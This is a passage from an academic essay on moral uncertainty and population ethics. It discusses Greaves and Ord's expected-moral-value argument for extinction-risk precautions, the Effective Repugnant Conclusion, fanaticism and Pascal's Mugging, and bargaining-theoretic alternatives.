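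Greaves's talk *Repugnant Interventions* is about choosing between charitable causes. Many donors think that preventing child deaths and funding contraception are both among the best things they can do. Greaves describes a couple who would have six children, three of whom would die young. If a donor funds both causes, the couple might have three children who all survive. Three children grow up either way, and the only difference is that three short lives never begin. Greaves finds that cost-benefit analyses of saving children count the years of life gained and ignore overpopulation, while those of family planning do the reverse. Greaves then suggests total utilitarianism as a consistent basis for comparing the two.

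Applying the expected moral value (EMV) approach would make it easier to support both saving children's lives and preventing births. Suppose a child's life contains 60 good years and each additional person reduces existing people's welfare by the equivalent of 20 good years. On the total view, saving a child is worth 40 and preventing a birth is worth −40. With 10 percent credence in the total view and the rest in a person-affecting view, saving a child is still worth 40, but preventing a birth is worth 20 − (0.1 × 60) = 14. The total view doesn't determine the result because the numbers on each side are small.

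In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues for reducing existential risk on several grounds. *Ethics of existential risk* lists these as the future, the present, the past, civilizational virtues and cosmic significance. The argument from the present doesn't require giving any weight to people who may never exist.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill go further and argue that in a wide range of decisions, the best option is among those with the best effects on the very long run. In an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, Greaves gives a rough figure of 10^15 future people in expectation. Putting that number into the extinction estimate lowers the credence needed to 0.07 percent. Greaves stresses that even without the total view, "the longtermist thesis is still reasonably plausible", because one could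 also raise the average well-being of future people, for instance by influencing the character of a lasting world government or the values of a powerful AI system.

That reply should satisfy someone who holds the average view. It is less convincing to someone who holds a person-affecting view, because our actions change who will be born, as Plant (2023) points out in a review of *What We Owe The Future*. If a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela, it hasn't made any particular future person better off. The 2017 argument could still help here by showing that a modest credence in the total view is enough.

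The paper's influence is clearest in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill's book for general readers. MacAskill argues for the total view but, as Plant explains, uncertainty leads him to a critical-level view with a "low but positive critical level". He reaches it by averaging critical levels, as Greaves and Ord describe. But he rejects the person-affecting intuition as untenable instead of using overpowering to deal with it. Plant complains that MacAskill spends only about four pages defending the total view, which many philosophers regard as a non-starter. MacAskill could have replied that readers need only give the total view a few percent credence, though he would then have had to defend EMV as well.

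Rozendal (2019) addresses the overpowering result in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, arguing that asymmetric views have unbounded stakes, as the total view does.

### How long, how predictable and how good?

An expected future of a million years requires a low risk of extinction, at least once the present dangers have passed. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If extinction were that likely in every century, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries. The precaution would then save about 420,000 lives but lose seven million, so it would do more harm than good even on the total view.

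David Thorstad develops this objection in *High Risk, Low Reward*. If the risk is the same in every century, then removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century of human life, because the survivors face the same danger in the next. A high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't make reducing it more valuable. Longtermists usually reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall if we get through it. Thorstad answers that it would have to fall very far and fairly soon, and he doubts there is good evidence that it will. But even a modest chance of such a fall adds a lot to the expected value of surviving this century. If there is a 10 percent chance that surviving brings the risk down to 1 in 10,000 per century, the expected future is at least 100,000 years and the credence needed is at most about 10 percent.

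Alexandrie and Eden raise a different challenge in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, published in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They accept the total view but dispute the demographic assumptions behind putting extinction first, particularly that humanity's numbers would fully recover from any smaller catastrophe. If a disaster left every later generation 1 percent smaller for a million years, there would be 700 billion fewer lives. Preventing a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would save as many lives in expectation as the precaution in the extinction estimate. This weakens the case for giving extinction a special status, but the total view would outweigh the person-affecting view in the same way for these smaller catastrophes.

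Predicting the effects of our actions is a separate problem. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney models the chance that later events cancel out the difference we make. He finds that the longtermist case remains strong for someone who maximizes expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Plant doubts that anyone has deliberately changed the distant future. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, that is a short time compared with a million years. Extinction is perhaps the best answer to this doubt because it is permanent, and Greaves calls it "a really good example of a locked-in change".

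It is still hard to know which actions make extinction less likely. Greaves's 2016 slides give the example of population size. A larger population would probably speed up dangerous technology more than it speeds up the development of good institutions, which depends more on the passage of time. So even on the total view, having fewer people now might be better. If a precaution has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to lower the risk, and the credence needed rises from 1 to 10 percent.

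Schliesser goes further and doubts that such probabilities mean much. He quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that for some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Greaves replies, in the interview with Koehler and colleagues, that our ignorance of distant consequences is as much a problem for people who focus on the near term, since their actions have distant consequences too. That seems right, but in the extinction estimate we know much more about the five weeks of life that each person gives up than about the 1 in 100,000.

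Finally, the estimates assume that future lives will be about as good as present ones, or half as good in the settlements. Mogensen notes that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on how good humanity's survival would be. MacAskill concludes that the future is likely to be good, though Plant calls this speculative. If there is a one-in-four chance that the average future life will be as bad as present lives are good, the expected value of survival is half of what Greaves and Ord assume, and the credence needed doubles to 2 percent. If a bad future is more likely than a good one of the same size and intensity, survival has negative expected value on the total view. A large future population would then strengthen the case against the precaution.

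## Is the result a reason to reject the expected-value rule?

Anyone who finds the total view implausible can object that if ranking options by expected moral value (EMV) lets that view settle questions about extinction and space settlement, the ranking method may be wrong. Greaves and Ord take this objection seriously, and one of their own results makes it more tempting.

### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

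Many people give the total view a low credence because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but under EMV a low credence doesn't avoid that conclusion. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in the average view and 1 percent in the total view, and assumes that the two views value benefits equally in a population of ten billion. EMV then ranks a population at welfare level 0.1 above ten billion people at level 50 once the first population has about 500 trillion members, a hundred times the five trillion required on the total view alone.

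The general claim, which Greaves and Ord call the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any world, EMV ranks some other world higher even though nobody in it has a life more than barely worth living. In general, EMV implies only the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion, in which the vast population's lives are barely above a person's effective critical level. For people whose effective critical level is above zero, EMV doesn't imply the Effective Repugnant Conclusion.

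Greaves and Ord doubt that this will satisfy many critics. Someone with 49 percent credence in the total view and 1 percent in a view with a critical level of 10 has an effective level of 0.2, so a vast population at welfare level 0.3 is enough. A much higher level would make the conclusion milder but bring back the other problems of critical-level views.

Greaves and Ord think the effective version of the Repugnant Conclusion is easier to accept than the original. Most rivals of the total view imply that the happy world is better by a fairly modest amount, while the total view implies that a large enough drab world is better by an enormous amount. So someone can believe the happy world is probably better and still see why the drab world might rank higher under uncertainty. Greaves and Ord still expect many people to find the effective version repugnant.

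Greaves and Ord also think that structural comparisons don't avoid the result, because the Repugnant Conclusion was always about populations as large as one likes. This seems too strong. If one equalizes the stakes of just the two worlds being compared, the person in the example ranks the happy world higher at any population size. But with that method, as noted earlier, an irrelevant third option can change the ranking.

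### Insurance or mugging?

Greaves and Ord agree that overpowering is sometimes absurd. If someone is more than 99.9999 percent sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, a minute credence that it is wonderful shouldn't decide what they do, no matter how wonderful it would be. The same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. In Pascal's Mugging, a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. If you give his story any credence, you can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

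Abandoning the expected-value rule altogether because of this case would be an overreaction. The rule explains well why people insure their houses, even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1 percent. Greaves and Ord conclude that any repair to the rule should affect only cases that combine tiny probabilities with enormous stakes.

Greaves and Ord think the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion resembles the mugging, because it follows from any credence above zero and many people find it repugnant. They think the realistic cases are more like insurance. Given the state of population ethics, an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in the total view and critical-level views together. The verdicts in these cases are also fairly mild, since most people already think that human extinction would be very bad. Greaves and Ord find it implausible to avoid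 the results by giving no credence at all to the total view, which a sizeable minority of specialists accept.

However, the 1 percent credence in the total view is only one of the two probabilities involved. The other is the chance that the precaution prevents extinction, which is 1 in 100,000 in the extinction estimate. The chance that the total view is true and the precaution makes the difference is therefore only 1 in 10 million. For comparison, Greaves and Ord say that a reasonable credence that burning cats is good would be "well under" one in a million.

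Acting on such small odds is not absurd in itself. People fasten their seat belts even though the chance of dying on a short car journey is of roughly the same order. But the small chances add up over a lifetime of journeys, whereas repeating a precaution against extinction does not spread the moral risk, because if the total view is false, it is false every time. A hundred such precautions would also reduce present people's lifetime well-being by a tenth, and the chance that the total view is true and the program prevents extinction would still be only 1 in 100,000.

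The extinction case also differs from insurance in the size of the stake. Giving up 0.1 percent of everything you have to guard against a 1-in-10-million loss makes sense only if the loss is at least 10,000 times as great as everything you have, and no homeowner faces a loss like that. The case differs from the mugger's offer too, because the mugger can promise whatever reward he needs, while the figure of 10,000 future generations rests on evidence about how long species last. The extinction case therefore seems to lie between the two, and anyone certain of the total view would still face its 1-in-100,000 gamble.

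Greaves and Ord concede that rejecting EMV because of their main results "does not seem unreasonable", and they don't argue against doing so. Earlier critics focused on theories with infinite stakes, which one might dismiss as badly formed. In these cases, the total view's stakes are finite and the credence in it isn't negligible, so a critic has to find another rule.

### Can a local repair work?

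If there is no good way to exclude the mugging while keeping the insurance, the middle position that Greaves and Ord favor is hard to defend. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) argues that the available repairs for fanaticism fail for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the general rule of which EMV is a version. Fanaticism means letting a theory or outcome of tiny probability decide a choice because its claimed stakes are enormous.

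One repair is to put a ceiling on value, so that a tiny probability can't be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number. But the total view has no ceiling, since each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. A version with a ceiling would be a different theory, so it doesn't help anyone who still has some credence in the original.

Alternatively, a person might leave the theories as they are and put the ceiling on how much they let any theory's stakes count. Baker considers this a plausible response. Suppose someone has 99.999 percent credence in a moderate theory and 0.001 percent in a fanatical one:

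| Option | Value on the moderate theory | Value on the fanatical theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 |

The expected values are about 10 for A and 15 for B. If the values instead count for less and less as they approach a ceiling of 100, A scores about 10 and B about 5. But a ceiling also hides differences that matter. If one theory has 100,000 at stake and another has 10,000, both count as 100. Someone with 49 percent credence in the first and 51 percent in the second would then follow the second, which seems wrong.

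In the extinction estimate, the result would depend on where one puts the ceiling. The precaution's gain on the total view is 693 million lives' worth of well-being, and its loss on the person-affecting view is seven million. With a sharp ceiling at 100 million, the total view would need about 6.5 percent credence to prevail, instead of 1 percent. With a ceiling at 10 million, it would need about 41 percent. It is hard to see what would justify either ceiling. Baker adds that a morally uncertain person should also be unsure whether to use a ceiling at all. If they weigh the two rules by their stakes, the rule without a ceiling may win because its stakes are so much larger. Baker tentatively suggests that no further rule governs the choice between them, so people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know which it is.

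Discounting small probabilities leads to a dilemma. If the discount never reduces them to zero, large enough stakes still determine the choice. If it does, a gamble with a near-certain gain of a penny and a tiny chance of doom is worth taking, because the chance of doom is given no weight.

Nobody knows that the total view is false, so we would not exclude it by ignoring theories that we know to be false, just as we know the mugger is lying. Baker argues that we also don't know that all inflated versions of ordinary theories are false, because an inflated version gives the same verdicts for the same reasons as the original and differs only in how much is at stake.

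Rescaling the theories so that each has equal influence removes the fanaticism, but Baker thinks it goes too far. Someone might be equally confident in Dudeism, a religion that advises people to take it easy and is modeled on a character in *The Big Lebowski*, and in Peter Singer's view that affluent people must give a great deal to those in need. If both views have equal influence, this person has no more reason to help others than to go bowling.

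MacAskill and colleagues reply to the charge of fanaticism that the same problem arises for uncertainty about facts. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there, but they think the best one will probably also be the best for moral uncertainty. They also suggest that absolutist theories, such as one on which lying is always wrong, might only rank options and not measure how much worse one is than another. That would keep such theories from dominating the sum, but the suggestion doesn't apply to the total view, which does measure differences in value.

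The general reply shows that fanaticism isn't a special defect of MEC, but the two problems may still need different solutions. A person can perhaps limit how strongly they prefer any outcome, but they can't limit how much value a moral theory they believe might be true assigns to it. As Baker points out, some rival rules for moral uncertainty avoid fanaticism entirely.

### Accepting fanaticism

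Another response is to accept fanaticism, at least for uncertainty about facts. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Most people find it absurd to choose the research. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

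The positive argument begins with a trade almost anyone would accept, giving up the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9999 percent chance of saving ten billion. The next trade lowers the probability by the same proportion and again vastly increases the number of lives. If every trade in the series is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. After about 16 million trades, the probability of saving anyone is below 1 in 10 million. To stop the series, one must hold that at some point no increase in the number of lives can make up for a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of saving them.

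A ceiling on value does stop it, but then the right choice can depend on events it doesn't affect. If the total value of the world is already close to the ceiling, additional lives add little value. How much we should sacrifice to prevent extinction might therefore depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how happy they were. Parfit raised a similar objection to the average view.

Wilkinson's arguments make it harder to dismiss fanatical conclusions as plainly irrational. But Wilkinson assumes the total view and considers uncertainty only about outcomes. For someone who is 99 percent sure that the total view is false, the arguments support EMV only if moral uncertainty works like factual uncertainty, which critics of EMV can deny. Wilkinson also answers the worry that a person won't live long enough for such gambles to succeed, by pointing out that many people make moral choices,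 so a policy of taking long shots will eventually succeed somewhere. As with the precautions, this doesn't help if the long shot is a moral theory, because all those people succeed or fail together.

### Following one theory, or striking a bargain

My Favourite Theory avoids fanaticism by ignoring the stakes. Under this rule, someone with 60 percent credence in presentism and 40 percent in the total view should reject the precaution even if it would save a billion times as many lives. The rule also protects them from the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't protect people whose favorite is the total view. It also has the familiar problem that its verdict depends on how theories are counted. If the 60 percent is split equally between presentism and necessitarianism, the total view becomes the favorite and the person should accept the precaution, even though both of the other views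 count against it.

A compromise might do better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine that each theory has a representative and that the representatives bargain over what to do. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people, adjusted to give more weight to theories with more credence. The chosen option, X, is the one with the highest value of

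(V₁(X) − d₁)^c₁ × (V₂(X) − d₂)^c₂ × …

The symbols mean the same as in the EMV formula, except that each credence is now an exponent. The new term, d₁, is the value the first theory assigns to the "disagreement point", the outcome if the representatives fail to agree. The method needs no common unit between theories, because multiplying all of one theory's values by a million scales every option's score equally and so doesn't change the choice.

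Suppose the only options are to take the precaution or not, and each theory's disagreement value is the value it assigns to the option it ranks lower. Someone with 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in a person-affecting view should then take the precaution with 1 percent probability, for instance by drawing lots. The number of future people does not affect this probability. The same goes for a choice between a happy world and a vast drab one.

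Stakes start to matter when the representatives bargain over several issues at once. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give her budget to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense view.

| Jenny's choice | Value on total utilitarianism | Value on the common-sense view |
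|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, then under this method she should flip a coin for each. If she treats them as one, she should let two die and spend the money on extinction risk, so each theory prevails on the issue it ranks as more important. Even if her credence in total utilitarianism were only 1 percent, with these values the money would have a 20 percent chance of going to extinction risk, compared with 1 percent if she decided about the money separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how one divides decisions the problem of small worlds, and they see no principled way to choose a division except to plan one's whole life at once.

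The disagreement point is also hard to set, since nobody knows what would "happen" if moral theories failed to agree. Suppose that in the extinction case disagreement would reduce present people's well-being by a tenth, a loss that both theories count as equal to 700 million lives. The person-affecting representative then has much more to lose from a failed bargain, and a credence of about 2 percent in the total view is enough to make the precaution certain. A badly placed disagreement point can thus restore much of the influence the method was meant to remove. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe the method as only "somewhat more resistant" to fanaticism than MEC.

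In the 2019 draft of "A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty", Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, in which each theory's values are scaled to have the same spread. In the published version (2024), they considered it an open question which approach was better.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a disagreement point where each representative gets a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that representative's theory, and spends it as they like. The representatives depart from this only if they can make a deal that benefits them all. Someone who is unsure between two charities therefore splits their donation, as many philanthropists already do.

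In Greaves and Ord's Procreation case, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. Per unit of money, fertility treatment is worth 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism, contraception is worth −10 and 10, and nets are worth 3 on both. If each view's representative spends half the money on their favorite cause, the effects cancel out. Both do better if they agree to spend everything on nets.

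With equal credences and these values, EMV also favors the nets. But if Jane has 70 percent credence in total utilitarianism, fertility treatment has an EMV of 4 per unit of money and nets have 3, so EMV favors spending everything on fertility treatment. Under the bargaining rule, she gives about a third of the money to fertility treatment and two thirds to nets. Multiplying the values on total utilitarianism by ten doesn't change the bargain, but it would make EMV favor fertility treatment even at equal credences.

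This approach might support the extinction precaution without any overpowering. With 1 percent credence in the total view, its representative controls 1 percent of a person's resources, and the precaution reduces that person's well-being by about 0.1 percent. If well-being and resources fall roughly in proportion, the precaution would use only about a tenth of the representative's share. Settling space reduces present people's well-being by a tenth, so without a deal the total view would need about 10 percent credence to support it, compared with 1 in 100 million under EMV. That 10 percent threshold would stay the same even if the settlements were a thousand times larger. Critics of overpowering will welcome this, but it means that the value of the settlements matters only through deals between representatives.

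Choices that can't be split are the main difficulty. Kaczmarek and two colleagues discuss someone with 10 percent credence in a theory that favors pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 percent in one that forbids it. This person could give the theories' representatives lottery tickets in proportion to credence, which means a 10 percent chance of pushing the man, or choose the option most likely to win the lottery. Kaczmarek and the two colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the lottery is plausible. Choosing the likeliest winner avoids the randomness, but when the representatives of two theories can't reach a deal, it means following the theory with more credence, whatever the stakes.

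Their answer to the problem of small worlds is that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on now. For Jenny, this means treating her two choices as one. But someone with 1 percent credence in the total view could then set aside 1 percent of a budget to prevent extinction, yet reject every precaution that came up for a separate yes-or-no decision.
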